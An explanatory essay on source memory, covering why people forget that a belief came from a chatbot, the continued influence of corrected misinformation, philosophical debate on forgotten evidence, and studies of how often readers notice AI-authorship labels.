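# How people forget that a belief came from an AI system, and why it matters

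## Remembering a claim and remembering where it came from

People often remember a claim but forget who or what told them. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to keep fruit fresh and reads that bananas ripen faster next to apples. A month later, this person tells a friend the same thing and adds, "I read it somewhere." Neither of them can now judge the claim by its source.

Psychologists distinguish item memory, which is remembering that one has met a claim, idea or text before, from source memory, which is remembering where, when or from whom it came. Source memory is more fragile. Huang and Shanks (2021), in *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information*, note that ageing and poor attention during learning both harm it more than they harm item memory. Most source memory errors are minor. Mitchell and MacPherson (2017), in *The Cognitive Neuroscience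 of Source Memory*, give the example of raving about a new restaurant to the friend who recommended it. They also mention more serious errors, such as remembering that one took one's heart medicine after only thinking about taking it.

People forgot where their beliefs came from before chatbots existed, but chatbots give them many more claims whose source they can forget, and write false claims in the same even prose as true ones. Few experiments have tested memory for AI sources directly. The theory comes from decades of research using spoken words, printed lists and newspaper-style stories, so applying it to chatbots is an inference.

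### How a person works out where a memory came from

Source monitoring is the judgement a person makes about where a memory came from. Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993) set out the source monitoring framework in *Source Monitoring*. According to Marcia Johnson and Karen Mitchell, in an encyclopedia entry also titled *Source Monitoring*, a remembered experience typically has no label naming its source, so the person has to infer it.

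During an event, the mind stores some of its features, such as the place, the voices, the colours, and the person's feelings and thoughts at the time. When some of these later come back along with a claim, the person infers its source, roughly, by comparing them with a general sense of what memories from various sources are like. In an example from *Monitoring what is real*, a news story that comes back with sound and no pictures probably came from the radio. Things a person only imagined tend to come back with less sight and sound and more trace of the mental effort of imagining them. These tendencies overlap, and some dreams are more vivid than some waking events, so the same procedure that usually identifies the right source will sometimes identify the wrong one. Misattribution, which means assigning a remembered item to the wrong source (oneself included), therefore needs no separate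 mechanism.

Most judgements about where a memory came from are quick, but people slow down and look for further evidence when a mistake would matter. Johnson and Mitchell describe someone who vividly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party, then recalls that Frank was out of town that week.

When people remember few details about where a claim came from, they rely on other cues. One is plausibility. *Source memory for advertisements* gives the example of a person who decides that a statement must have come from a left-wing newspaper because it fits the newspaper's politics. This works as long as sources say what people expect of them. Another cue is how easily a person takes something in. Huang and Shanks describe an experiment by Kelley and colleagues in which participants saw some words and heard others. In the test, each word flashed up briefly, and participants were more likely to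 judge that they had seen it earlier if they managed to read the flash, whether they had actually seen the word, heard it or never encountered it. They mistook the ease of reading a word for a memory of having seen it.

Researchers disagree about how much ease and familiarity affect source judgements. Some theorists hold that only recollection can help a person choose between two equally familiar sources, such as a male and a female voice. Huang and Shanks tested this indirectly. In one experiment, 48 students studied words in large or small type, in the upper or lower part of a screen. At the test, each word emerged slowly from visual noise, and the students pressed a button once they could read it. Across the experiments, participants read a word sooner when they later reported its source correctly. This is consistent with ease playing a role, but it is only a correlation. A word that a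 student learned well might be both quicker to read and easier to link to its source.

People also mistake their own inferences for things they were told. After hearing that a man dropped a delicate glass pitcher, people often remember hearing that he broke it. So a reader could credit a chatbot with a conclusion the reader drew alone, or remember a chatbot's conclusion as their own.

Johnson and Mitchell list conditions that make source errors more likely, including divided attention, sources that resemble each other, and lax or hurried judgement at the time of remembering. A chatbot's answer resembles many other sources because it is text on a screen, much like a search result, a news site or an online encyclopedia, with no face, voice or room attached. But the person typed a question and waited for the reply, and that effort may leave a trace that helps them remember the source. People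 tend to remember material they produced better than material they only read (psychologists call this the generation effect). However, a trace of effort also normally marks a thought as one's own, so the framework alone does not settle whether it would make source errors more or less likely.

### Never noticed, lost, or ignored

The words "I read it somewhere" can cover three quite different failures, and a good deal turns on keeping them apart.

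The reader may never have noticed the source. According to *The effect of disagreement on children's source memory performance*, people seem to acquire most of their beliefs without source tags and work out a source later when they need one. Someone who takes the banana fact from a summary at the top of a search page may never have registered that software wrote it, in which case they have no memory of the source to forget.

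A reader may know on the day that a claim came from a chatbot, but a month later remember only the claim. This is more likely when the claim was weakly learned, because the details that identify the source were never firmly linked to it. A reader who at first discounted the claim because of its source may also stop discounting it. This is one way to explain the sleeper effect, in which a message from a distrusted source sometimes grows more persuasive with time.

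In other cases, the reader remembers the source but acts as if it made no difference. If asked, they can say that the claim came from a chatbot and that chatbots make mistakes, but the claim still shapes what they say and decide. The problem is in their reasoning rather than their memory.

With a single test a month later, an experimenter cannot tell whether people never noticed the source or forgot it, since either way they can't name it. The experimenter has to ask about the source right after people read the claim and again after the delay, and check separately whether they rely on the claim. The remedies differ too, since a more prominent label should help people who would not have noticed the source, while a record to look up later should help people who forgot it. It is hard to see how either would help people who remember the source and rely on the claim anyway.

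### The warehouse fire

Psychologists came to take the last of these three failures seriously because of experiments on corrections, though it sounds like the least likely. People who learn that a piece of information is false often keep using it in later reasoning, which is called the continued influence effect.

Wilkes and Leatherbarrow devised the classic test, a story about a warehouse fire, in 1988. Hollyn Johnson (not the Marcia Johnson of the source monitoring framework) and Colleen Seifert used a modified version in *Memory and Discredited Information* (1992). Sixty-four University of Michigan students each read a booklet of 13 short reports about the investigation, one to a page, without turning back. Two groups read in the fifth report that a storage closet held cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. Both then read a correction that the closet had been empty, one group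 on the next page and the other in the twelfth report. A control group was told from the start that the closet was empty and never read about paint or gas.

The students then wrote down what they remembered, spent ten minutes on an unrelated task, and answered a questionnaire. Ten questions asked for facts from the reports, and ten asked for inferences, such as what could have caused the explosions or why an insurer might refuse to pay. The last two checked whether the students had noticed a correction.

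| | Never heard of paint or gas | Corrected on the next page | Corrected later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions of the paint or gas as if real, per student | 1.0 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Inferences that fit careless storage, per student | 1.3 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Students who recalled the correction | n/a | 90.9% | 100% |

The last row is surprising because nearly everyone remembered that the closet had been empty, yet they still blamed the fire on its supposed contents. The pattern stayed the same when Johnson and Seifert left out the few students who had missed the correction.

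The researchers varied the timing of the correction to test whether readers draw conclusions from the paint and gas before it arrives, then fail to trace and undo them. If so, an immediate correction should work much better than a late one, because it leaves readers almost no time to conclude anything. It worked no better, so readers seem to have used the discredited information afterwards, while answering the questions.

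*I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were true* (Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek, 2023) repeated a 1994 version of the experiment with 44 French speakers online. For each of six questions, participants divided ten points among four possible answers. Those who had read the false report and its correction gave a total of 21.7 points to answers that fitted the report, against 15.8 in the control group. The difference was 0.69 standard deviations, less than half the 1.52 of the original experiment, and with so few people the plausible range ran from almost zero to 1.29.

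The control group is also a problem, and it seems to me a more serious one than the sample size. Laurent and colleagues discuss an earlier attempt by Connor Desai and Reimers, whose control group read the correction, which mentioned paint and gas cylinders, but not the false report. That group brought up the paint and gas as often as the people who had been misled. So part of the effect may come from mentioning something flammable in a story about a fire. The control groups of Johnson and Seifert and of Laurent and colleagues read no such mention, so neither experiment can show whether misled readers still believed the false report or just still had the idea in mind. Johnson and Seifert recognized this possibility themselves. The difference may matter little in practice, since a correction usually has to name what it corrects, but it does change the explanation of what went wrong in the reader's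 mind.

### Why a remembered correction fails

One explanation is that people build a causal account of events, and correcting the story only by saying "the closet was empty" removes the cause without replacing it. The explosions and toxic fumes still need explaining, and readers often use a complete account that they know is partly wrong rather than an incomplete one. If this is right, a correction that supplies another cause should work better. Laurent and colleagues list this among the methods known to reduce the effect, and give the example of adding that the fire was a criminal act.

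The other explanation is that people fail to retrieve the correction when it matters, even if they could report it on request. On this view, the question can bring the false claim to mind automatically, while the correction takes effort to recall. *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* treats the two explanations as complementary and adds that people may also make a source-memory error, confusing the source of the misinformation with the source of the correction.

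The plainest version of the retrieval explanation, that people just forget the correction, already looks weak after the warehouse results. Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates*, put more pressure on it. In two large online experiments, Americans read mock social media posts about invented candidates. Some candidates faced an accusation of misconduct which a second post then refuted. Participants rated these candidates lower than candidates whom nobody had accused, by about half a standard deviation straight away and about a quarter after two days. The researchers then looked only at candidates for whom a participant could later pick out exactly which posts had appeared. The lower ratings remained, even at two days. (When participants chose between pairs of candidates the result was less clear, but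 few people had enough well-remembered pairs to count.)

This does not rule out the retrieval explanation, because recognising a refutation on the screen shows that the memory exists, not that the person consulted it while rating the candidate. The causal-gap explanation also has trouble with the candidates, because rating a candidate doesn't require finding a cause and clearing one leaves no event unexplained. Cohen and colleagues suspect that emotion is responsible, because people recognised accusations better than refutations after a delay. I think the causal gap explains the results for stories well, and something more like the pull of a vivid accusation explains judgements of people.

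So far, all this applies to claims from chatbots only by analogy. Every reader got the fire investigator's second message minutes after the first, in the same booklet, but someone who picked up a wrong fact from a chatbot may never see a correction.

### When a right answer is a guess

Experiments on source memory have a measurement problem. If a test offers two possible sources, a person who does not remember which one was correct will still be right about half the time by guessing. People also do not guess evenly between the sources, which makes the problem worse.

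In a hypothetical case, a reader sees 100 claims in a chatbot's answers and another 100 in a newspaper. A month later, the reader sees all 200 again, mixed with new ones, and labels each as new, from the chatbot or from the newspaper. The reader recognises 80 claims from each source and, for simplicity, labels every unrecognised claim as new. Of each 80, the reader remembers the source of 20 and guesses the source of the other 60, choosing the newspaper two times in three because people expect to find facts there.

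| | Answers "chatbot" | Answers "newspaper" | Answers "new" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 chatbot claims | 20 remembered + 20 guessed = 40 | 40 guessed | 20 |
| 100 newspaper claims | 20 guessed | 20 remembered + 40 guessed = 60 | 20 |

The reader names the correct source for half of the recognised chatbot claims and three quarters of the recognised newspaper claims. Memory for the two sources is identical, at one in four, and the whole difference comes from guessing. Simply counting correct answers would therefore wrongly suggest that chatbots are easier to forget as a source.

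A processing-tree model takes such scores apart. It treats each answer as the end of a branching path: does the person recognise the item, and if so remember its source, and if not, which way does the person guess? Each branch has a probability. Batchelder and Riefer (1990) introduced a family of these models in *Multinomial Processing Models of Source Monitoring*, and *Cognitive Load Does Not Affect the Behavioral and Cognitive Foundations* lays out one tree in full for the faces of cheaters and cooperators. In its notation, with *D* for recognising the item, *d* for remembering its source, *b* for guessing that an unrecognised item is old and *g* for guessing one particular source, the chance that a chatbot claim draws the answer "chatbot" is

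*D* × *d* + *D* × (1 − *d*) × *g* + (1 − *D*) × *b* × *g*.

Only the first term represents memory for the source. People can answer "chatbot" for a newspaper claim only through the other two terms, so if recognition and guessing are the same for both kinds of claim, subtracting the rate of "chatbot" answers for newspaper claims from the rate for chatbot claims leaves *D* × *d*. In the invented case, that is 40 minus 20, or 20 in a hundred. Dividing by the 80 recognised gives the true figure of a quarter.

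The new claims measure guessing. In an experiment in *Adaptive memory*, participants judged some words for their usefulness in surviving on grasslands and others for their usefulness in moving abroad. In one condition, they later claimed to have judged 15% of the new words, assigning 7% to survival and 8% to moving. These answers could not have come from memory, because the words had not appeared in either task. In another condition, participants wrongly assigned new words to moving more often than to survival, 11% against 6%.

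The model treats remembering a source as all or nothing. But the findings on ease and partial memory that Huang and Shanks review suggest that people can have a faint memory of a source, which lets them identify it more often than chance without recollecting it. This kind of tree model has to classify that faint memory as either memory or guessing.

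## Why a forgotten source matters: the false-feedback experiment

Forgetting a source does no harm as long as the source was good. If it turns out to be bad, the person has to work out which beliefs to give up, which is hard if they no longer remember which ones came from it. Psychologists found in the 1970s that people do this poorly even when they learned recently that the source was bad and remember it clearly.

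### Invented scores for reading suicide notes

Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, gave 60 high school girls 25 pairs of suicide notes, each with one real note and one fake, and asked them to pick the real one. The experimenters presented this as a test of social sensitivity and empathy, and gave out invented scores. They told some girls that they had chosen correctly 24 times out of 25 and others only 10 times, and they gave a third group a middling score.

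The experimenters then explained to half of the girls that the scores had been chosen at random in advance, so they could not reflect anything the girls had done. These girls understood and accepted this. But those who had received high scores still rated their own ability higher, and predicted they would do better at the task in future, than those who had received low scores.

A second experiment, with 144 female undergraduates, added observers who watched a participant work, overheard the score, and then overheard that it was invented. The observers' pride was not at stake, but the invented score also continued to influence their opinion of the participant's ability. Wishful thinking about oneself therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

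Researchers who deceive participants normally explain the deception afterwards, in a debriefing. When the experimenters explained only that they had invented the score, the false impressions largely survived. The effect generally disappeared when they also explained how such impressions can outlast the evidence for them, a method Ross and colleagues called process debriefing.

Ross and colleagues suspected that people start explaining an outcome to themselves as soon as they hear it. A girl who is told she scored 24 may recall how well she understands her friends, and a girl who is told she scored 10 may recall times she misread someone. These memories didn't come from the experimenters, so they remain when the experimenters withdraw the score. Something similar could happen with a chatbot's answer. Someone who reads in a chatbot's answer that a colleague's medicine causes fatigue may start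 noticing how tired the colleague looks, and keep noticing it after finding out that the answer was wrong. This is an inference from a different situation. In the experiment, a person in the room gave the invented scores, and the scores were about the participants' own abilities, which people think about a great deal.

Information can keep affecting people after it is withdrawn, but how much varies. Greenspan and Loftus (2022) point out that evidence still affects jurors' verdicts after they are told that it is inadmissible and that they should disregard it. But inadmissible evidence is often true, so a juror may have good reason to believe it and still be obliged to ignore it. In *Unringing the bell*, Ryan, Ballantyne and colleagues (2024) put 123 people through a procedure for planting detailed memories of events that never happened, using background information from relatives. They then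 debriefed the participants, and report that this succeeded. Feelings may be harder to correct than beliefs. In a dissertation by Miketta, people felt worse after the other players in a virtual ball-tossing game apparently shut them out. A supposedly very effective kind of debriefing did not change this, and the after-effects lasted for several hours.

### Harman on losing track of reasons

Each girl knew where her score had come from and that it was worthless, so strictly speaking she had not forgotten a source. She just did not connect the score with her opinion of herself.

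The philosopher Gilbert Harman treated this as important in *Change in View* (1986), his book on how a reasonable person revises beliefs. He compared two theories. On the foundations theory, a person must keep track of what each belief rests on and drop any belief that has lost its support. On the coherence theory, a person may keep a belief until they find a positive reason to doubt it.

Harman thought that the foundations theory was too demanding. Few people can remember why they first came to believe that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and the theory would require them to abandon that belief and most of their others. He also thought it would be unwise to try to keep track of one's reasons, since they would clutter limited memory and attention. So he proposed that people should give up a belief when they come to think that their reasons for it are no good, but need not give it up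 just because they have forgotten the reasons.

Harman used this to explain the suicide-note experiment. The girl believes the experimenters when they tell her they invented her score. But she has kept no record that her high opinion of her own judgement rests on that score, so it does not occur to her that the opinion has lost its support. By contrast, Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system (1979), a computer program, stores the reasons for each statement it accepts. When someone deletes a reason, the program withdraws any statement that depended on that reason alone. On Harman's account the girl is not being unreasonable, because people with limited memories cannot keep track of the reasons for all their beliefs.

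Godden (2012), in *Rethinking the debriefing paradigm*, disagrees and defends the common-sense view that keeping the belief is irrational. Without relying on the foundations theory, Godden argues that the debriefing gives participants what Harman's own theory requires, a positive reason to think that their grounds were no good.

Who is right seems to depend on how much the girl could have noticed at the time. She had probably never judged a suicide note before that day, and with a little thought she could have noticed that the score was her main reason for thinking herself good or bad at it. The success of the process debriefing also suggests that people can make the connection when prompted. That favours Godden, at least for answers given soon after the debriefing. A year later, people may be unable to recall the connection however hard they think. They can then hear that a source was bad,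 and believe it, without realising that it affects any of their own beliefs.

### Broccoli and the tabloid

This raises the question of whether people are justified in holding beliefs whose sources they have forgotten. In *Internalism Exposed* (1999), Alvin Goldman used such beliefs to argue against internalism, the view that only what is in a person's mind can determine whether their belief is justified. He imagined a woman, Sally, who read in the science section of the *New York Times* that broccoli is good for her. A year later she still believes this, but she has forgotten where she read it and has come across no other evidence for or against it. Her belief seems justified, even though the article that justified it is no longer in her mind.

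In *Internalism Defended*, Feldman and Conee (2001) reply that Sally still has a good deal in her mind that supports the belief. The memory may be vivid, and she may feel confident of it. She has often heard that vegetables are healthy, and she knows she is generally right about this sort of thing. If she had none of this, they doubt her belief would be justified.

Goldman anticipated this kind of answer and changed the story so that Sally got her belief from the *National Enquirer*, a supermarket tabloid. Everything else stays the same, including her trust in her memory. If that trust justifies her belief in the first story, it also does in the second. Goldman rejects this conclusion because Sally surely does not know that broccoli is healthy if a tabloid was her only source.

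Feldman and Conee agree that Sally does not know that broccoli is healthy, but they think her belief is justified because she reasonably supposes that she learned it from a reliable source. She is wrong about the source, but broccoli happens to be healthy. Philosophers call this a Gettier case, meaning a justified belief that is true only by luck.

On their view, forgetting a bad source can make a belief justified, an odd consequence that they accept in part. Sally's belief was unjustified when she first read the tabloid, because she had reason to distrust the tabloid, but it is justified now that she has forgotten the source. They explain that Sally's usual care about sources supports whatever she remembers, unless she knows that a particular claim came from a tabloid. They add that Sally might also believe that peas are healthy, having read it in the *New York Times* and forgotten that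 too. She now has no more reason to doubt one belief than the other, so it would be unreasonable for her to drop only one.

An internalist can deny that forgetting helps. Barnett's *Internalism, Stored Beliefs, and Forgotten Evidence* describes a "diachronic" internalism, on which a person's past states of mind can count as well as present ones. The reason Sally once had to distrust the tabloid could then still count against her belief. A common argument for internalism rests on the question of what else the person ought to have believed. In one of Barnett's examples, Tamron has every reason to think that Al is an expert meteorologist and believes his forecast of rain, although Al is a crank. Tamron would be stubborn to doubt him, so believing him must be justified. Barnett accepts this argument against people who hold that Al's hidden incompetence makes the belief unjustified, but denies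 that it requires anyone to ignore forgotten evidence.

Feldman and Conee's defence assumes that Sally "knows herself normally to be judicious about her sources". A habit of asking chatbots could undermine this assumption. Suppose she remembers 100 claims about food. Eighty came from reference works that are right 95% of the time, and twenty from a chatbot that is right 70% of the time on this subject (the figures are invented). On average, 76 of the first group and 14 of the second are true. If Sally remembered the sources, she could trust the eighty and check the twenty. If she has forgotten them, the best she can do is give every claim the same 90% chance of being true, which is slightly too low for most and much too high for the rest. If half of the claims came from the chatbot, that figure would fall to 82.5%, including for the claims from reference works.

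In a similar example of Barnett's, Willie hears from Al, a crank, that it will rain and from Ginger, an expert, that it will not. Ginger's forecast alone could have given him knowledge, but because he cannot tell which of them is the expert, Al's forecast deprives him of it.

Sally can still use a correction that names the false claim. If she reads that broccoli is not healthy after all, she only needs item memory to recognise the claim. But to apply a report that last year's health pages in the *National Enquirer* were made up, she would also need source memory, which she doesn't have. A newspaper can usually name the story it got wrong, but readers warned that a chatbot invents answers on some subject usually have to work out for themselves which of their beliefs are affected.

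### One chatbot answer, counted three times

A small calculation shows how much this can matter. A reader thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, so the odds are 1 to 1. The claim then appears in a chatbot's answer, and the reader judges that the chatbot is three times as likely to produce it if the claim is true as if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating on evidence, multiplies the odds by three. The odds are now 3 to 1, which raises the probability from 50% to 75%.

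The reader then learns that the chatbot made up the answer and would have given it whether or not the claim was true. The answer is therefore no evidence either way, so the reader should return to 50%. (They should not go lower, since an invented answer can be right by luck.) To return to 50%, though, they have to remember that the chatbot raised their confidence to 75%. If they remember only thinking that the claim was probably true, they won't know that this belief needs revising.

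Now suppose that, before the news of the fabrication, two colleagues mention the same claim without saying that they got it from the same chatbot answer. If the reader treats the three reports as independent, the odds become 3 × 3 × 3, or 27 to 1, a probability of about 96%. But the colleagues would have repeated the chatbot's claim whether it was true or false, so their reports add no evidence and the probability should still be 75%.

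| What the reader remembers or knows | Before the news | After the news |
|---|---|---|
| All three reports go back to one chatbot answer | 75% | 50% |
| Their own report came from the chatbot, but the colleagues' reports seem independent | 96% | 90% |
| Nothing about where any report came from | 96% | 96% |

The reader in the middle row remembered their own source and correctly revised their belief to account for it, but still ends up 90% confident in a claim that deserves 50%, because of what the colleagues left out.

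Repetition can be evidence. If each colleague had checked the claim separately, and would always pass on a true claim but pass on a false one only half the time, each report would double the odds that the claim was true. The three reports together would bring the odds to 12 to 1, or 92%. If the colleagues had instead each asked the chatbot separately, getting the same answer three times would be some evidence that it was not making things up at random, but would not help detect a mistake it makes every time.

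People double count even when they can see that their sources overlap. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019), Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann paid participants to estimate a hidden number from the signals of four computers. One group saw the four signals. The other group saw the first computer's signal and three averages, each combining that signal with one from a different computer. Both groups had the same information, because the second could work out the original signals with a little arithmetic.

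Suppose the first computer gives 400 and the other three give 0. The four signals average 100. The second group would see 400, 200, 200 and 200, and a participant who took these at face value would estimate 250. Many, but not all, participants made this kind of mistake. Most could do the necessary arithmetic, and drawing their attention to the underlying signals improved their estimates a great deal. So knowing where reports come from does not guarantee that people will count them properly. Enke and Zimmermann's participants could at least see the overlap on the screen, whereas people in an office learn of it only if their colleagues remember the chatbot and mention it.

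### Whether forgetting is a sensible economy

Harman's point about clutter also suggests that these drawbacks may be acceptable. People meet far more claims than they will need to revise, and remembering where each came from would take effort that is seldom useful. A careful reader has also already taken the source into account. The reader who went from 50% to 75% gave the chatbot the weight it seemed to deserve at the time. As long as nothing new turns up about the chatbot, that 75% already includes everything the source had to contribute, so the reader loses nothing by forgetting it.

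The arithmetic is correct, and it probably settles the matter for most everyday trivia, but it assumes that people store the 75%. Harman held that belief is mostly all or nothing, because keeping a probability for every claim, and for how claims bear on one another, would soon become unmanageable. If he is right, the reader will tend to remember the claim as true or not at all, and will lose the discount along with the source. People who save effort by dropping reasons will probably drop degrees of confidence too. The sleeper effect suggests that discounts do sometimes fade in this way.

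Discounting a claim because it came from a chatbot also protects only the reader who does it. A friend who hears the claim from that reader, without knowing its source, may well trust the reader more than they would have trusted the chatbot.

How much harm forgetting a source does therefore depends on the claim. Suppose someone takes a thousand facts from a chatbot in a year, and twenty later turn out to be fabrications. If the twenty are trivial claims about fruit, memorising a thousand sources to correct them isn't worth the effort. If one is the dose of a medicine, it may be worth remembering where that one came from, but the person would have to recognise which claims are likely to matter when they read them. A saved chat log would keep every source without any effort, but they would still have to suspect that a belief came from the chatbot before thinking to look there.

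## Trivia read on AI and human websites

People who remember that software wrote a claim can know it may need checking, even if they don't know whether the software was ChatGPT or Gemini. Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *Who—or What—Told You?*, tested whether people store the fact that a claim came from software when nobody asks them to.

### Who said what?

The study used the "Who said what?" method, which Taylor and colleagues introduced in 1978 and which psychologists have since used to study whether people sort one another by features such as gender or age. Participants read or hear statements from several speakers and later try to match each statement to its speaker. If they confuse one woman with another woman more often than with a man, they have probably stored the speaker's gender even though they have forgotten which speaker it was.

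Metzger and colleagues replaced the speakers with websites. In their example, a reader learns on ChatGPT that volleyball comes from Massachusetts. If the reader forgets the site but remembers that an AI system wrote the statement, they may wrongly name Gemini as the source but will not name Wikipedia.

The 101 participants, all native German speakers aged 18 to 50, took part online. They imagined preparing for a pub quiz and read short descriptions of six websites. According to a pilot study, three had AI-written content and three had human-written content, but the researchers did not mention this division. Participants then saw 84 trivia statements, each in a simplified screenshot of one of the sites. The researchers paired statements with sites at random, so the content gave no clue to the source. After an unrelated task, participants took an unannounced test that mixed the 84 statements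 with 42 new ones. For each statement, they answered "new" or picked the website where they thought they had seen it.

Confusions within a category are common even when people remember nothing. Someone who guesses blindly about a statement from an AI site can go wrong by choosing one of two other AI sites or one of three human ones, so 40% of the wrong sites will be AI sites anyway. Metzger and colleagues therefore used a processing-tree model, which separates remembering from guessing, and got these estimates:

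| Probability of | AI sites | Human sites |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising a statement (one estimate for both) | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Remembering the exact site of a recognised statement | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Remembering the kind of site when the exact site is gone | 0.00 | 0.12 |

Participants remembered the trivia well but almost nothing about where they had read it. The model's estimates imply that they would place about 16 of every 100 statements from AI sites on the correct site, compared with 15 by guessing. About 41% of the wrong sites they chose for these statements would be other AI sites, compared with 40% by guessing. For statements from human sites, about 44% of the wrong choices would be other human sites.

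The data are too thin to conclude that people remember when a statement came from a human site but forget when it came from an AI site. The estimate for human sites (0.12, standard error 0.05) is reliably above zero and the estimate for AI sites (standard error 0.06) is not, but the gap between them is only about one and a half times its own standard error, by a rough calculation that treats the two estimates as independent. Participants may also have remembered that a statement came from an AI site one time in ten without this experiment detecting it.

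### Poor memory for every website

The experiment shows that people who read a long run of trivia can learn the facts and remember hardly anything about which sites they came from, whether AI or humans wrote them. It does not show that AI sources are especially easy to forget, because participants rarely remembered the human sites either. They could have ignored the difference between AI and human authors and still remembered that a statement came from Wikipedia, but they rarely remembered even that.

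Metzger and colleagues acknowledge that participants may never have paid attention to the sources. This seems the most likely explanation, because the test came in the same session, which left little time for forgetting, and people preparing for a pub quiz have no reason to care where an answer comes from. But participants might have noticed each site as they read and then lost track, because each of the six sites appeared with about 14 different statements. The researchers did not ask about the source straight after each statement, which could have shown whether participants had noticed it.

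Participants also didn't type questions of their own that they could later remember, so the experiment is closer to skimming search results with an AI summary at the top than to having a conversation with ChatGPT.

Metzger and colleagues plan a follow-up with an American sample and more visible sources to see whether people then remember the AI category. If so, the researchers also want to find out who remembers it best and which website features help. They expect trust to matter, because earlier research on human sources linked lower trust to stricter source monitoring. The follow-up could separate two explanations for the first study's result. If people remember the sites better but still confuse ChatGPT with Wikipedia as often as with Gemini, they notice their sources but do not sort them into AI and human. If they remember both the sites and the category better, the problem was probably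 attention, and a more visible label might help. The researchers do not mention a delayed test for forgetting.

### A note under a nutrition text

Metzger's participants had to work out for themselves that some of the sites were AI sites. In *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, König, Podszun and colleagues (2026) told about half of their readers directly that AI had written the text. They recruited German adults who matched the population in age, gender and education, and analysed the answers of 774. Each person read one short text about diets, supplements or snacks, which ChatGPT had written and a nutritional scientist had checked. For 383 of them, a line immediately below the text read: "Note: This text was written by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence." The other 391 saw no source.

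Participants rated the text, drafted a WhatsApp message passing the information on to a friend, and then answered whether the text had mentioned who wrote it. Of those shown the note, 58.5% said it had not. Another 159 said it had, but only 135 of them could name ChatGPT or AI as the author. That is about 35% of the readers shown the note, though the text was under 200 words long. Guessing explains little of this, because 93.1% of those who saw no note correctly said there was none.

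These participants also seem not to have noticed the source. The note came at the very end, when readers may already have been moving on. König and colleagues point out that participants expected questions about the text, so they may have concentrated on its content. People also tend to check sources when two texts contradict each other, and these participants read only one. Some may have been careless, as people in paid online panels can be, although all had passed two attention checks. Participants with more education and more knowledge of nutrition were more likely to identify AI as the author.

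Few people mentioned AI when they passed the information on in a WhatsApp message. Of the 569 people who wrote a usable message, 17 did, which is at most about 6% of the roughly half who had seen the note. Two of the 17 mentioned AI only to explain that they distrusted it and would not write a message, and two others expressed doubts about the information. A moment later, 135 people could name the author, so most of those who had noticed the note evidently left AI out of their messages. It may not have seemed worth mentioning in a chatty message to a friend.

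Labels on pictures do little better. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults a real news article about protests in California. Some saw the original agency photograph and others a closely matched AI image, with or without a line giving its origin. When asked afterwards whether the image was AI-generated, 51.6% of those who saw the labelled AI image said yes, compared with 45.8% of those who saw it without a label and 47.2% of those who saw the real photograph without a credit. If readers who missed the label guessed in the same way as readers who had none, only about one in nine of those shown the labelled AI image answered from the label. Readers spent more than 90 seconds on the page on average, so they had time to see it.

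People notice disclosures more often in a laboratory. For *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026), researchers tracked the eye movements of 40 people on a research campus as they read AI-assisted news. Six said they had not noticed or read the disclosure in at least one session. The researchers excluded these six from their analysis, which is reasonable for studying how a disclosure affects people who read it. The results therefore describe only those readers, and the two online experiments suggest that they can be a minority.

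### Knowing that one talked to a chatbot

People who talk to a chatbot usually know that they are doing so. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot. One group saw a card with an AI label before the conversation and a banner throughout it, and 97.8% of them later recalled the label. In every group, including the one with no label, 98% or 99% knew that they had been talking to an AI chatbot.

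However, 29.5% of the people who had no label also remembered seeing one, as the source monitoring framework would predict. They knew they had been talking to a chatbot, may have seen such notices elsewhere, and probably inferred that there had been one here too. Some of the correct answers in the labelled group must also have been guesses, though not many. If the people who missed the label guessed "yes" at the same rate, about 97% of the labelled group truly remembered it.

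These results are compatible with those of Metzger and colleagues because the two experiments tested different memories. It is easier to remember talking to a chatbot this afternoon than to remember that a particular claim came from that conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did not test whether people remembered the source of particular claims. A person could correctly report having used a chatbot all year and still be unable to say which of their beliefs came from it.

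### Remembering Facebook and forgetting the newspaper

Participants in all these experiments answered questions about the source within a single session. Researchers who study news have waited longer and asked about stories people chose to read. The Reuters Institute's *I saw the News on Facebook* describes a British study from spring 2017 in which researchers tracked, with permission, the news stories participants opened on desktop computers. They surveyed participants 10 to 48 hours later about which news brand had published a story and how they had reached it. The 1,609 participants answered 3,128 of these surveys.

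| How the reader reached the story | Correctly named the news brand | Correctly named the route |
|---|---|---|
| From another page on the brand's own site | 81% | not reported |
| Social media | 47% | 67% |
| Search engine | 37% | 57% |

Readers who came through a platform remembered the platform better than the publisher. The gap between routes shrank when the story came from a reader's main source of news. These readers named the brand 72% of the time after a search and 80% after following a link on social media, so familiarity explains much of the difference. Familiarity may also help people guess. When people failed to name the right brand, they mostly said they could not remember, but the next most common answer was the BBC. Anyone who guesses the BBC will sometimes be right, and the percentages include those lucky guesses.

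How often readers named the publisher also varied with the kind of story. Readers who reached an explainer through a search engine named its publisher only 24% of the time. Explainers are the closest thing in the study to a chatbot's reply, because they answer a specific question in a fairly standard form.

American readers did only slightly better after a much shorter wait. In Pew Research Center's *How Americans Encounter, Recall and Act Upon Digital News*, about 2,000 adults answered short surveys twice a day for a week in 2016. When they had followed a link to a story within the past two hours, they wrote down the name of an outlet 56% of the time on average. Pew did not track their browsing, so it could not check whether the names were right. Ten percent of the readers wrote "Facebook". Younger Americans named outlets less often than older ones, while in Britain people under 35 did better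 than older people on stories they had reached through search or social media.

Even the lowest of these overall results, 37% for search, is far above what Metzger's participants managed minutes after reading. Part of the difference is that the news surveys did not correct for guessing. People in the surveys were also recalling one story from a site they had visited, while Metzger's participants were recalling 84 statements they had not asked for. The near-zero estimates for websites are therefore probably close to the worst case, and someone who asks a chatbot one important question may remember much better where the answer came from.

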